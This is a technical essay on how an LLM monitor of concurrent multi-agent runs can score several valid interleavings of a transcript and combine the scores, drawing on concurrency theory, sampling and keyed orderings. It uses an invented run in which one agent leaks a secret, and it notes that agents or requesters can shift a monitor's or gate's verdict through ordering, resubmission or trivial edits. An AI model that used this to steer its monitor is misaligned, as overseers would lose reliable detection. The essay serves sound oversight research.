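# Scoring a concurrent agent run in several orders and combining the monitor's verdicts

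## Why a concurrent agent run has many written orders, and how several readings are combined

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, writing messages, calling tools such as a search engine or a command line, and reading what the tools return. Developers increasingly let several agents work at once. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a main agent hands parts of a task to subagents and keeps working while they run. The subagents' results reach the main agent at unpredictable times. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex have built-in support for subagents. Since agents make mistakes and can misbehave, an operator may give the transcript of a run to a monitor, a second language model that reads it and returns a suspicion score or a verdict.

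A monitor reads text from top to bottom, so a program has to put all the agents' steps in a single sequence. Each agent's own steps already have an order, but when several agents work at the same time, many orders of their combined steps are equally faithful to what happened, and the monitor's score can change with the order it reads. One remedy is to have the monitor read several of these orders separately and to combine the scores. Nobody appears to have published a test of the complete remedy on interleaved transcripts of several agents. The case for it rests on related evidence from theorems about concurrent systems, statistical theory, and experiments on models that compare answers, authorise actions or reread a single transcript.

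### Events without an order

Computer scientists met the problem in networks long before there were agents. In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, Lamport (1978) defined a relation, "happened before" (→), between events in processes that exchange messages, without using clocks. It is the smallest relation that obeys three rules. If a process does *a* and later does *b*, then *a* → *b*. If *a* sends a message and *b* receives it, then *a* → *b*. If *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, then *a* → *c*. Two events are concurrent when neither happened before the other.

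The arrow means only that a could have influenced b. Concurrent events can happen an hour apart, as long as no chain of messages leads from the earlier one to the later one.

Lamport's rules cover only messages, but agents also affect one another through the things they share. Chauhan and Garg (2014), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Partial Orders for Modeling Concurrent Computations*, give the rule for programs with shared memory: when one thread releases a lock on some data and another thread then acquires it, the release comes before the acquisition. The natural counterpart for agents is a shared file. If agent B reads what agent A wrote, the write comes before the read. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) uses a similar model, in which a look-up in the agents' common memory returns the most recent earlier write. If the file is later overwritten,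 the overwrite must also stay after the read, or the transcript would show B receiving text that was no longer there.

These rules give a partial order, which records which events had to come before others and leaves concurrent events unordered. An interleaving, or linear extension, is a written order of all the events that respects the partial order. Lamport showed how to get one by numbering the events and breaking ties with an arbitrary ranking of the processes. He also pointed out that other clocks give other orders, and that the events determine only the partial order.

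Sorting a log by timestamp gives one order, but that order can mislead a reader. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example from code review. One agent runs tests and reports a pass to a second agent, the committer, which decides whether to merge a change. A further check then finds a failure, but the committer approves the merge before the message about it arrives. A log sorted by sending time puts the failure before the approval, so a monitor working from that log would block the merge. Bollig's monitor evaluates only the information available to the committer when it approved the merge, and allows it. Both monitors check a logical formula and don't use a language model. Still, a language model reading the sorted log would find a merge after a failed test, and may well judge the merge reckless. The same run looks blameless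 if the log lists the failure after the merge.

Both texts record the same run. Reordering the transcript does not rerun the agents, so it does not show what they would have done had the message arrived sooner.

### How many orders there are

For agents that never interact, the number of interleavings is the number of ways to shuffle their steps together while each agent's own steps stay in sequence. With n₁, n₂, …, n_m events per agent it is

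(n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)! / (n₁! × n₂! × … × n_m!).

Two independent agents with 10 events each have 184,756 possible interleavings, and three have about 5.6 trillion. At one reading per second, a monitor would need about 176,000 years to read every order of the three-agent run. Messages and shared files reduce the count, because each dependency they create rules out the orders that contradict it.

From here on, the example is a small invented run. Agent A does a1, a2 and a3 in that order, and agent B does b1, b2 and b3 in that order. In a2, A writes a secret to a shared file, and in b2, B reads the file and sends the secret out. The other four events are routine and touch nothing shared. The two sequences can be interleaved in 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways, but a2 has to come before b2. That holds in half of the 20 orders, so 10 remain.

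In 4 of those 10, a2 comes directly before b2. In another 4, one routine event separates them, and in the last 2, both b1 and a3 come between. In a real transcript the gap could be hundreds of lines. The example also shows that concurrency is not transitive, a general point made by Chauhan and Garg. Here a1 is concurrent with b1, and b1 with a3, yet a1 comes before a3. One therefore cannot sort the events into blocks of concurrent events and shuffle only within the blocks.

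### Score, threshold and two sources of variation

M(π) is the score, between 0 and 1, that a monitor returns on reading interleaving π. The operator chooses a threshold τ and flags the run if the score is at least τ. In a made-up example, the monitor returns 0.9 when a2 comes directly before b2 and 0.3 otherwise, and τ is 0.6. With a single reading, 4 of the 10 valid orders lead to a flag. The order effect, the change in score that comes from the written order alone, is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

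Real monitors also have rerun noise, meaning that the same text can get a different score when it is read again. This happens because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the servers that run them are not perfectly repeatable. Comparing one reading of one order with one reading of another therefore measures the effect of order and rerun noise together. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, separate the two for security tests of agents and for gates, which are language models that allow, block or escalate a proposed action before an agent carries it out. They define the influence of a change as the share of verdicts that differ between two states of a run, such as two orders of the same evidence, and the floor as the share that differ on a plain rerun. Only an influence above the floor counts as evidence that the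 order matters.

They show with a simple case that the converse fails. An item gets a positive verdict with probability 0.5 in one order and 0.6 in another. Two readings in different orders disagree half the time, and so do two readings in the first order, so the influence equals the floor even though the order has an effect. Detecting that effect requires reading each order many times and comparing how often the verdict is positive.

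In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, an audit of models that handle text and images, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) use a similar control. They put each question in six orders, measure the share of questions whose answer changes at least once, and subtract the share that change when the model gets one order six times. A test of the remedy on agent runs would need the same control. Averaging six readings of one fixed transcript already smooths out rerun noise, so using several orders has to do better than that with the same number of calls.

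### The procedure

The remedy has five steps.

1. Recover the partial order of the run from its record.
2. Draw K interleavings π₁, …, π_K that respect it.
3. Have the monitor score each one in a fresh call, which gives s₁, …, s_K.
4. Combine the K scores into one with an aggregation rule.
5. Compare the result with a threshold, and flag the run or let it pass.

Software can recover the dependencies by recording them as the agents work. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built such a recorder to replay failed runs. It stores a graph of which events depended on which, and it stores the observed order of events separately because the graph may permit several valid schedules. Step 1 requires the graph, and the observed order is only one of the interleavings.

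A vector clock does the job with less bookkeeping. Each agent keeps one counter per agent, raises its own counter at every event, and attaches all its counters to whatever it sends. The receiver takes the larger value in each position and then counts its own event. If the shared file carries the counters of its last writer, the events of the example get these values, with A's counter first:

- a1 (1, 0), a2 (2, 0), a3 (3, 0)
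- b1 (0, 1), b2 (2, 2), b3 (2, 3)

One event comes before another exactly when their values differ and none of the first event's counters is larger than the second's counter in the same position. So a2 comes before b2, while a3 and b3 are concurrent because each is ahead in one position. *Token Coherence* (2026), a scheme for keeping agents' copies of shared documents up to date, orders writes this way. It treats full vector clocks as optional, on the grounds that plain version numbers are enough for a single document but may fall short when changes in one document depend on another.

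If nobody recorded the dependencies, we can try to infer them. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) collects traces from different models on the same task, treats each as a possibly noisy linear extension of a hidden partial order, and estimates that order statistically. This requires many runs of the same task, but a monitor often has only one run of a new task.

Missing links and false links in the recovered partial order cause different problems. If the record lacks the link between a2 and b2, half of the orders drawn will show B sending out a secret that A has not yet written. Links that never existed reduce the number of possible orders, and treating the log's own sequence as binding leaves exactly one. Finding out how much of the partial order ordinary logs preserve would require examining records of real runs.

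To draw the example's 10 valid orders with equal probability, one can write A on three cards and B on three, shuffle them, read off the sequence of agents, and discard any result in which b2 precedes a2. Building the transcript step by step, with a coin toss whenever both agents have an event ready, also produces only valid orders, but some are much more likely than others. For instance, b1 a1 a2 a3 b2 b3 comes up one time in 4, and a1 a2 b1 b2 a3 b3 one time in 32. Shuffling and discarding becomes wasteful in long runs with many links, where random-walk methods can approximate an even draw.

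Each order gets a fresh call because, if a monitor had all K versions in one prompt, reading one version could affect how it judges the next. *Judged in Company* (2026) gives reason to expect this. In that study, models judged many items in a single prompt, and under one wording of the instruction, regrouping the items changed between 9.9 and 21.0% of the decisions. Those were separate items, not versions of one run, so the size of the effect may be different here.

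People usually combine repeated scores with one of three aggregation rules. The last column shows the result of each rule for three readings of the example. The reading with a2 directly before b2 scores 0.9, and the other two score 0.3 each.

| Rule | Combined score | Flags the run if | Example, τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max(s₁, …, s_K) | it is at least τ | 0.9, flagged |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_K) / K | it is at least τ | 0.5, not flagged |
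| Vote | (number of s_k that are at least τ) / K | it is more than 1/2 | 1/3, not flagged |

If the monitor read all ten valid orders, the maximum would be 0.9, the mean 0.54 and the vote share 0.4, so more readings would not make the rules agree here. The maximum flags a run if any reading reaches τ. At a common threshold, it therefore flags every run that the mean or a majority vote flags, plus others, including harmless ones. An operator therefore has to set the threshold separately for each rule and each K.

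The mean and the majority vote can disagree in either direction. With a threshold of 0.6, scores of 0.9, 0.55 and 0.55 raise a flag under the mean, which is 0.67, but not under the vote, because only one score is above the threshold. Scores of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.1 raise a flag under the vote but not under the mean, which is 0.47. The mean depends on the size of each score, so using it assumes that the monitor's numbers have a stable meaning. The vote depends only on whether each score is above the threshold.

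### Two answers and many orders

The remedy is based on a practice in model evaluation. Language models that compare two answers tend to favour one position, often the first, as later experiments confirm. Evaluators therefore ask twice, swapping the answers the second time. In *Rehearse* (2026), for instance, a verdict counts only if the judge reaches it in both orders, and otherwise the judge abstains. Bounite and Iklassov apply the idea to gates. Their gate sees the evidence in three orders, and its three decisions have to agree. The orders are computed from the content and a secret key so that whoever submits the request cannot choose them. An operator could likewise use a secret key to select the interleavings of a run, since an agent that can choose when to act has some influence over the order in the log.

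When a judge compares two answers, it reads them in both possible orders, so apart from rerun noise the combined verdict cannot depend on which answer was listed first. Paruchuri and colleagues sample six orders of a question's parts, or use every order when there are fewer than six. The invented run has ten orders, which is still few enough to read them all. With 184,756 orders, the K readings are only a sample, and a different sample of the same run can give a different verdict.

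Swapping the two answers in a pair also cancels a fixed preference for the first position, because each answer appears first once. Reordering a transcript can't cancel position bias this way, because reversing any valid interleaving of the example would put a3 before a1. Every valid version ends with late steps of A or B, so a monitor that gives too much weight to the end of a transcript will always favor those steps over a1.

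## What can be proved about order invariance when orders are sampled

If a monitor reads every interleaving of a run, the order in which the log lists concurrent events does not affect the combined verdict. If it reads only a random sample of them, the log's order still does not affect the probability of each verdict, but two samples of the same run can lead to different verdicts. An operator can remove this variation by computing the sample from the run's content and a secret key, if the monitor always gives the same text the same score.

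### Reading every order

Suppose the monitor is deterministic, meaning it has no rerun noise, and let L be the set of all interleavings of a run. An aggregation rule is symmetric if its result does not depend on the sequence in which the scores arrive. The maximum, the mean and the vote are all symmetric.

If two logs of the same run list its concurrent events differently, they still give the same partial order, which alone determines L. The monitor gives each member of L the same score in both cases, so any symmetric rule receives the same collection of scores and returns the same result. This proves exact invariance. In the invented run, each rule gives the same result whichever of the ten valid orders the log used.

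The proof fails if the two logs give different partial orders, which can happen when software infers the dependencies from timestamps. Exact invariance also doesn't imply accuracy, since a monitor that gives every run a score of 0.3 is exactly invariant.

Designers of neural networks use the same construction for inputs that have no natural order. Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2018), in *Janossy Pooling*, turn any order-sensitive function f into an order-insensitive one by averaging it over all n! arrangements of a sequence h of n items:

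f̄(h) = (1/n!) × Σ f(h_π), summed over all permutations π.

The permutations in this sum form a group, so applying one after another always gives a permutation in the same group. Shuffling the input beforehand therefore only reorders the terms of the sum.

The valid interleavings of a run usually don't come from a group of position changes. In the invented run, the order a1 b1 a2 b2 a3 b3 stays valid if the first two positions are swapped, or if the second and third are. But doing both swaps in that sequence gives b1 a2 a1 b2 a3 b3, where a2 wrongly precedes a1. A group that contained both swaps would also have to contain their combination, so no group produces exactly the ten valid orders. The exception is a run that falls into successive blocks, where all events within a block are concurrent and each block comes entirely after the one before it. The unordered evidence that a gate reads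 is a single such block.

The ten orders form an equivalence class, the set of all texts that record the same partial order. The proof of exact invariance requires only this. However, shortcuts that work for lists, such as rotating the items so that each appears once in every position, fail here because, like reversing a transcript, they can break the partial order.

Murphy and colleagues also reduce the computation by averaging a function of only k items at a time, which needs n!/(n − k)! terms. With six items and k = 2, that is 30 terms instead of 720. They prove that with a smaller k, the average can represent strictly fewer functions. This loss could be serious for a monitor. If it scored events one at a time and averaged the scores, it could not take into account that b2 sends out what a2 wrote.

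### What a sample preserves

For most runs, the monitor can read only K of the orders. Suppose a program draws these K orders at random, with probabilities that depend only on the partial order. Two logs of the same run then have the same probability of being flagged, so the verdict is invariant in distribution. It is not exactly invariant, because a second evaluation may draw different orders and reach a different verdict.

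Murphy and colleagues show that a single random permutation gives an unbiased estimate of the full average, and that more permutations reduce its variance. They also point out that the estimate is generally biased after a nonlinear step, such as comparing a score with a threshold. In the invented run, the mean over all ten orders is 0.54, below the threshold of 0.6, so the exact mean never raises a flag, but a sampled mean often does. The table assumes that the monitor is deterministic and that orders are drawn uniformly from the ten, with replacement.

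| Readings | Mean or majority vote flags | Maximum flags | Average value of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 35.2% | 78.4% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 31.7% | 92.2% | 0.85 |
| 25 | 15.4% | over 99.9% | 0.90 |
| Each of the ten orders once | never | always | 0.90 |

The mean and the vote share a column because 0.6 lies halfway between the two possible scores, 0.3 and 0.9. Under either rule, two separate evaluations of five readings each give different verdicts 43% of the time.

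Without rerun noise, the maximum over sampled orders can't exceed the maximum over all orders, so it underestimates the true maximum on average. An extra reading can raise the sampled maximum but not lower it, so on average it rises with K. Rerun noise can push the sampled maximum above the average score of every order, because a single reading may be unusually high. The maximum then keeps rising with K even if order has no effect on the monitor's scores.

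A sampled vote is least stable when the orders are almost evenly divided. If p is the share of orders that score at least τ, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a vote over K readings lands on the wrong side of one half to exp(−2K(p − 1/2)²). To bring this limit below 5%, the monitor needs 10 readings when p is 0.1 and 150 when p is 0.4. When p is 0.5, a vote over any odd number of readings raises a flag exactly half the time. The sampled mean is also unstable when the average score across all orders is close to the threshold.

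The number of readings needed in practice depends on the model. Murphy and colleagues found that accuracy on a protein classification task rose when they sampled three permutations instead of one, with diminishing returns by the seventh. But they had trained their networks on randomly permuted inputs, which encourages a network to ignore order. A monitor without such training may well need more readings.

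### Order variance and rerun variance

If a program draws an order at random and the monitor scores it once, the variance of that score is the sum of two parts. The order variance, σ²_order, is the variance of the average score from order to order. The rerun variance, σ²_rerun, is the variance among repeated scores of the same order, averaged over the orders.

The variance of a mean of K readings depends on how the operator spends them:

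- K independently drawn orders, each read once: (σ²_order + σ²_rerun) / K
- one randomly drawn order, read K times: σ²_order + σ²_rerun / K

Suppose a monitor scores runs from 0 to 10, with an order variance of 1.0 and a rerun variance of 0.25. The mean of five readings in different orders has a variance of 1.25/5 = 0.25. The mean of five readings of one order has a variance of 1.0 + 0.25/5 = 1.05, and even with a thousand readings of that order it would stay slightly above 1.0. If the order variance were zero, both methods would give a variance of 0.05, and reordering would not help.

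An operator could also compromise by drawing m orders and reading each r times. The variance is then σ²_order/m + σ²_rerun/(m × r). If the total number of calls, m × r, is fixed, only the first term can change, and it is smallest when every reading uses a new order. But with one reading per order, the operator cannot tell how much of the variation is rerun noise. To estimate this, the operator could run a pilot study that uses several orders and reads each one twice. Half the average squared difference between the two readings of an order estimates the rerun variance. The variance of the pair averages, minus half that estimate, estimates the order variance.

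When a run has few valid orders, the program can reduce the variance further by never drawing the same order twice. This multiplies the order part by (N − K)/(N − 1), where N is the number of valid orders. With N = 10 and the variances above, five distinct orders give a total variance of about 0.16 instead of 0.25. With all ten, the order part is zero, which agrees with the proof of exact invariance.

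### Orders computed with a secret key

A sample is repeatable if a program computes it instead of drawing a new one each time. Bounite and Iklassov do this with HMAC-SHA256, a function that turns a text and a secret key into a number that looks random to anyone without the key. Their program computes a key for each case from the main key and the case's identifier. It then uses the case key to compute a number for each item in a collection and sorts the items by increasing number. It repeats this with K independent main keys to get K orders.

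Their proof of invariance relies on each number depending only on the keys and on content. Every submitted order of the same items therefore gives the same K texts. A deterministic monitor gives those texts the same K answers, and the rule returns the same decision.

If the monitor has rerun noise, only the probability of each decision is the same, so Bounite and Iklassov advise that a gate return its first decision when a request is resubmitted. The keys must also stay the same between submissions, because otherwise a requester could resubmit a refused action until it was approved under some order. Renaming the request does not produce new orders, since the program computes the case identifier from the request's content. However, a requester who can edit that content can still get new orders by making trivial changes.

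Sorting the items alphabetically would also be exactly invariant and would need only one reading, but anyone who can name the items could then influence their positions. Murphy and colleagues discuss such canonical orders, fixed by the content, and warn that they are useful only if the order suits the task. A key does not remove the monitor's sensitivity to order either, because a different key might have led to a different decision. Experiments on gates have measured this effect.

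Bounite and Iklassov define keyed orders only for collections whose order carries no meaning. They exclude the turns of a conversation because their order is part of the content. The same objection applies to an agent's steps, because sorting a transcript by keyed numbers could put b2 before a2.

Their argument, however, seems to extend to a partial order. Call an event ready when all the events that must precede it are already in the text. The program repeatedly adds the ready event with the smallest keyed number to the text. Suppose the numbers are a1 = 5, a2 = 2, a3 = 9, b1 = 4, b2 = 1 and b3 = 7. At the start a1 and b1 are ready, and the program adds b1 because its number is smaller. It adds a1 next, because b2 has the smallest number but must wait for a2. The full order is b1 a1 a2 b2 b3 a3.

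Two logs of the same run give the same text, so a deterministic monitor gives them the same score. This is an inference from the published result, but it is easy to prove. A partial order has no cycles, so some event is always ready until the text is complete, and every event follows the ones it depends on. The choice at each step depends only on the partial order, the content and the key, which are the same for both logs.

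Details of the log can still break the guarantee. An agent may issue the same command twice, so the program needs a label to tell the two events apart, such as the agent's name and the step number within that agent's own sequence. A line number in the combined log, a timestamp, or a subagent name that reflects which subagent finished first would reintroduce the log's order. The program has to leave such details out of both the keyed numbers and the text the monitor reads.

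### Drawing interleavings evenly

All the averages above weight every valid order equally. To estimate them, a program has to draw each order with equal probability, which simple methods don't do. Suppose agent A has one event, agent B has three, and they never interact. There are four interleavings, one for each position of A's event. Choosing the next agent by coin toss puts A's event first half the time instead of a quarter of the time. The smallest-number rule is also uneven, in a different way.

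| Position of A's event | Even draw | Coin toss | Smallest keyed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |
| Third | 25% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Fourth | 25% | 12.5% | 25% |

Developers who test concurrent software have the same problem when they choose which thread to run next. *Fray* (2025), a testing tool for Java programs, offers a random walk that picks each available thread with equal probability, and a method that weights each thread by the number of relevant events it has left. In the example, the weighted method would give A's event a 1/4 probability of coming first and make all four orders equally likely.

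The correct weight of a choice is the number of valid ways to complete the order after it. When agents interact, counting the remaining events is not enough. In the invented run, both agents have three events, so sampling with those counts as weights would start with a1 half the time. But 7 of the 10 valid orders start with a1 and 3 with b1, because after b1 agent B must wait for a2.

Counting interleavings is hard in general. *Counting linear extensions* (Brightwell and Winkler, 1991) proved that the problem is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem that asks how many solutions exist when each proposed solution is easy to check. The proof shows that a fast method for counting interleavings would also give a fast method for counting the solutions of 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, and few computer scientists expect one to exist.

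Counting the possible interleavings of a run is much easier than the worst case when the run has only a few agents. A program can build a table of all the sets of events that could form the beginning of an interleaving. The number of ways to order such a set is the sum, over every event that could come last, of the number of ways to order the rest. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2ⁿ* (Oka, 2026) describes this standard method and bounds the size of the table by dividing the events into chains. Each agent's steps form a chain, so the table has at most (n₁ + 1) × … × (n_m + 1) entries. For three agents with 100 events each, that is about a million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. For ten such agents, the bound is about 10²⁰. Oka's new algorithm reduces the worst-case number of steps for n events from roughly 2ⁿ to 1.791ⁿ, which is still far too many for a run of 100 events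 with no useful structure.

Once the table is complete, the program can draw an order uniformly at random, choosing the last event first and working backwards. In the invented run, it chooses b3 as the last event with probability 7/10 and a3 with probability 3/10, then repeats the calculation for the remaining events.

For larger numbers of agents, a program can shuffle a valid order instead of counting. *Generating uniform linear extensions using few random bits* (Huber, 2025) describes the usual procedure, a Markov chain, which is a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. At each step, the program picks two neighbouring events at random and, if they are concurrent, swaps them with probability 1/2. Each swap is as likely as its reversal, and swaps of neighbours can turn any valid order into any other, so the process gradually approaches an even draw. *Mixing times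 of lozenge tiling and card shuffling Markov chains* proves that this takes on the order of n³ log n steps, and that some partial orders need that many.

Huber's algorithm samples orders exactly uniformly, using an average of at most 2.75 n³ ln n comparisons of neighbouring events for a run of n events. For 100 events that is fewer than 13 million comparisons, a trivial amount of computing compared with a single call to a language model. Uniform sampling is therefore practical for runs of moderate length, even though counting the possible orders is hard.

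An operator could combine even sampling with a key by generating the sampler's random numbers from the key and the run's content. The sampler would also have to start from an order that does not depend on the log, such as the one the smallest-number rule produces. Every log of the run would then produce the same K orders, and the sampling would not favour any valid order. This too is an inference, and nobody appears to have tested it on agent transcripts.

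Giving all orders equal weight is a convention. The events may not have been equally likely to happen in each order, and splitting one log entry into three changes the weights. Sampling evenly can also make a particular order very rare. For two independent agents with ten events each, the order that lists all of A's events before B's comes up on average once in 184,756 draws, so an operator who wants the monitor to read it has to select it directly.

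### Models that ignore order

Developers can change the model so that order has no effect, instead of combining many readings. Language models normally number the tokens in a text (words or parts of words) in sequence and compute each one from those before it. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, start the numbering of every item in a set from the same value and block the connections between tokens in different items. They prove that the output is then the same for every order of the items. A single reading therefore replaces a majority vote over all k! orders of k items, which would take 24 readings for four items.

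The modified model needs further training and must run at higher numerical precision, because otherwise rounding errors depend on the order of the computation. Egressy and Stühmer tested it on multiple-choice questions, where the items are separate answers. Two agents that never interact would fit this format, with each agent's transcript as one item. For the invented run, however, the format would lose the information that a2 came before b2. A natural extension would connect each event to the events before it in the partial order, but developers would have to build and train such a model and would need access to its weights. By contrast, reading several interleavings works with any monitor that an operator can call.

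## What concurrency theory says about which orders to read

Sampling evenly treats all valid orders alike. Engineers who debug concurrent programs instead choose which schedules to test, because they cannot try them all and a fault may appear in only a few. They have shown that a handful of schedules can include every pair of concurrent events in both orders. But most of this work assumes a checker that applies a fixed rule, and a language model does not apply one.

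### Conditions that possibly or definitely held

Cooper and Marzullo (1991), in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, considered a process that watches several others to find out whether the whole system was ever in a certain state. For agents, this might be a moment when two of them were editing the same file. The observed events often don't determine the answer, because they leave concurrent events unordered. Cooper and Marzullo therefore replaced the question with two that the observed events can answer. A condition *possibly* held if it was true at some point in at least one execution consistent with those events, and *definitely* held if it was true at some point in every such execution.

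The state of the invented run is the number of steps A has taken and the number B has taken. That gives 16 combinations, of which 12 can occur, because b2 has to wait for a2. Each of the ten interleavings is a path through these states from (0, 0) to (3, 3). On every path, just before b2, A has written the secret and B has not yet sent it out, so this condition definitely held. A finishes all its work before B sends the secret on only 4 of the 10 paths, so the condition "A has finished and B has not yet sent the secret" only possibly held.

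Cooper and Marzullo's program searches the states in order of total steps taken. To test "possibly", it stops at the first state where the condition is true. To test "definitely", it follows only the paths that have not yet met the condition, and it succeeds when no such path is left. This avoids listing the interleavings one by one, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of processes.

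If a yes-or-no monitor outputs 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, the maximum over all interleavings is 1 when it flags at least one of them, which corresponds to "possibly". The minimum is 1 when it flags all of them, which corresponds to "definitely". With numerical scores, the same tests compare the maximum or the minimum with the threshold. The made-up monitor flags 4 of the 10 orders, so its result is "possibly" but not "definitely". A majority vote is stricter than "possibly" and less strict than "definitely". A judge that compares two answers in both orders, and accepts a verdict only if both orders produce it, applies the "definitely" test.

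One flagged order proves "possibly", and one unflagged order disproves "definitely", so a sample of orders can be enough for either result. Disproving "possibly" or proving "definitely" requires reading every order.

### Where the comparison with a language model breaks down

Cooper and Marzullo argue that a "possibly" result deserves attention even if the condition was never true in the actual execution. If the condition describes an error, the error could have occurred, so the program almost certainly has a bug.

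This argument holds only if the checker applies the same condition to every order. In the invented run, B sends out what A wrote in all ten orders, so a program that traces the secret through the shared file would flag all ten. The invented monitor flags only the four in which the two steps are adjacent, because it misses the connection in the others. Its "possibly" therefore describes its own reading, since the leak happened in every order. A monitor can also find a connection that doesn't exist. Suppose one agent cleans up temporary files and another, working on something unrelated, reports a security warning. If the deletion comes right after the warning in the text, a model may read the deletion as a cover-up. Taking the maximum score would then produce a false alarm caused only by the order in which the steps were shown.

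A fixed condition can also mislead. In Bollig's code-review example, the failed check and the committer's approval are concurrent, so the approval possibly came after the failure. This points to a weakness in the workflow, because the committer does not wait for every check, but it is not evidence that the committer ignored a failure it knew about. Whether "possibly" is the right test depends on whether the operator is judging the system or one agent's conduct.

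An operator could reduce the problem by asking the monitor to name the events behind each flag. If the monitor claims that one event led to another, a program can check whether the partial order contains that link. A claim that depends on the order of two concurrent events would fail this check.

### Predictive monitoring

Researchers have extended the "possibly" question from single states to whole sequences of events. *Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages* (Ang and Mathur, 2023) defines predictive monitoring as deciding, from one observed run, whether some valid reordering of that run breaks a given rule. A reordering is valid if every program that could have produced the observed run could also have produced the reordering.

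They illustrate it with a small Java program that keeps a list and a counter. One thread adds an entry to the list and then sets the counter, while another clears the list and sets the counter to zero. In the observed run, the second thread finishes before the first one starts, and an ordinary monitor detects no error. In a valid reordering, the second thread runs between the first thread's two steps, which can leave the list and the counter inconsistent. A predictive monitor finds this order without running the program again.

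How much computation the search takes depends on the rule and on which reorderings are allowed. In the table, a finite-state rule is one that a program can check in a single pass while remembering only which of a fixed number of states it is in.

| Rule | Reorderings allowed | Cost of an exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any condition on the state of the whole system | All interleavings | NP-complete: no known method is fast in every case |
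| Each agent is in a given state at the same time | All interleavings | Proportional to states per agent × agents² |
| Any finite-state rule | All interleavings | Number of events raised to a power, typically the number of threads |
| Certain events occur in a given sequence, with any gaps | All interleavings | Proportional to the number of events |
| Any finite-state rule | Those that cut the run into at most k + 1 slices | Proportional to the number of events, for a fixed k |

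The second row comes from *Fast and Work-Optimal Parallel Algorithms for Predicate Detection* (Garg, 2020). The algorithm keeps one candidate state per process. If one candidate happened before another, the two cannot have existed together, so the algorithm permanently discards the earlier one and moves that process forward. The work grows with the number of states per process times the square of the number of processes. For five agents with 100 states each, that product is 100 × 5² = 2,500, whereas the agents can have up to 10 billion combined states.

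If only part of a condition is simple, a program can use that part to narrow the search. *A Distributed Abstraction Algorithm for Online Predicate Detection* (Chauhan, Garg and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with three processes and 28 combined states. Two simple limits on individual variables leave 6 states, so the program needs to check the more complicated part of the condition only in those.

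Such checks are fast enough for live systems. In *Using Weaker Consistency Models with Monitoring and Recovery for Improving Performance*, Nguyen, Charapko and colleagues (2019) used the "possibly" reading to monitor programs that share a database and must not work on neighbouring parts of a graph at the same time. In tests designed to cause many violations, they detected over 99.9% of the violations within 50 milliseconds when all the machines were in one region, and within 3 seconds when they were spread across several.

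The third and fourth rows of the table come from Ang and Mathur and the earlier work they build on. Ang and Mathur also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method can do substantially better than the third row in general. The number of steps makes this impractical for software that produces millions of events, but three agents with 300 events in total would need on the order of 300³ = 27 million steps, which is feasible.

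Farzan and Mathur (2026), in *Parametrizing Reads-From Equivalence for Predictive Monitoring*, consider a larger set of reorderings. They require only that each thread's own steps stay in sequence and that every read still gets its value from the same write. Suppose agent A writes a file and reads it back, and agent B later overwrites the file and reads it back. If both of B's steps move ahead of A's, each agent still reads the same contents as before, although the file ends up with different contents. A partial order that keeps B's overwrite after A's read excludes this reordering. No single partial order can describe the larger set, because B's two steps may come before or after A's but may not be interleaved with them.

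Searching all of this larger set is intractable even for simple rules, so Farzan and Mathur limit how far an order may depart from the log. They divide the log into at most k + 1 subsequences, or slices, and place these one after another. For example, if the log is a1 b1 a2 a3 b2 b3, taking A's events as the first slice and B's as the second gives a1 a2 a3 b1 b2 b3, with k = 1. For any fixed k, the check takes one pass and a fixed amount of memory. Raising k admits more orders, and eventually all of them, but the memory needed rises steeply.

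When two partial texts contain the same events and have brought the rule to the same state, these methods save time by treating them as one from then on. This is impossible with a language model, because the same events in a different order are a different input, and the order may affect how the model responds to later events. A monitor therefore has to read each order in full, and the operator has to decide which few orders to give it.

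### Covering every concurrent pair

A modest goal is to show the monitor every pair of concurrent events in both orders. The smallest number of interleavings that does this is the order dimension of the partial order. Equivalently, it is the smallest number of interleavings that together determine the partial order, because one event comes before another in all of them only if the partial order requires it.

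The simplest case is two answers that a judge compares. They have no required order, so the dimension is 2, and the two readings are the original and the swap. For a longer list of unordered items, two readings are still enough, because reversing the list reverses every pair. A transcript cannot simply be reversed, but the invented run also needs only two orders:

- a1 a2 a3 b1 b2 b3
- b1 a1 a2 b2 b3 a3

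The five concurrent pairs are b1 with each of A's three events, and a3 with b2 and b3. The two orders arrange each pair in opposite sequence. Both preserve the link from a2 to b2.

To build each of these orders, the program holds back one agent, writing that agent's next event only when no other agent has an event ready. Holding back B gives the first order above, and holding back A gives the second. This works in general because when the program writes an event x of the held-back agent, nothing else is ready, so every event still unwritten depends on x. All the events concurrent with x must therefore already be in the text. If x and a concurrent event y belong to different agents, the order that holds back x's agent puts y before x, and the order that holds back y's agent puts x before y.

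So one order per agent is always enough. For three independent agents with ten events each, three of the 5.6 trillion interleavings cover every pair. Fewer orders are enough when the width of the partial order, the size of its largest set of mutually concurrent events, is smaller than the number of agents. The width cannot exceed the number of agents, because two steps of the same agent are never concurrent. By Dilworth's theorem, the events can be divided into as many chains as the width, and the same rule works with chains in place of agents. If a run has ten agents but never more than three mutually concurrent events, three orders are enough.

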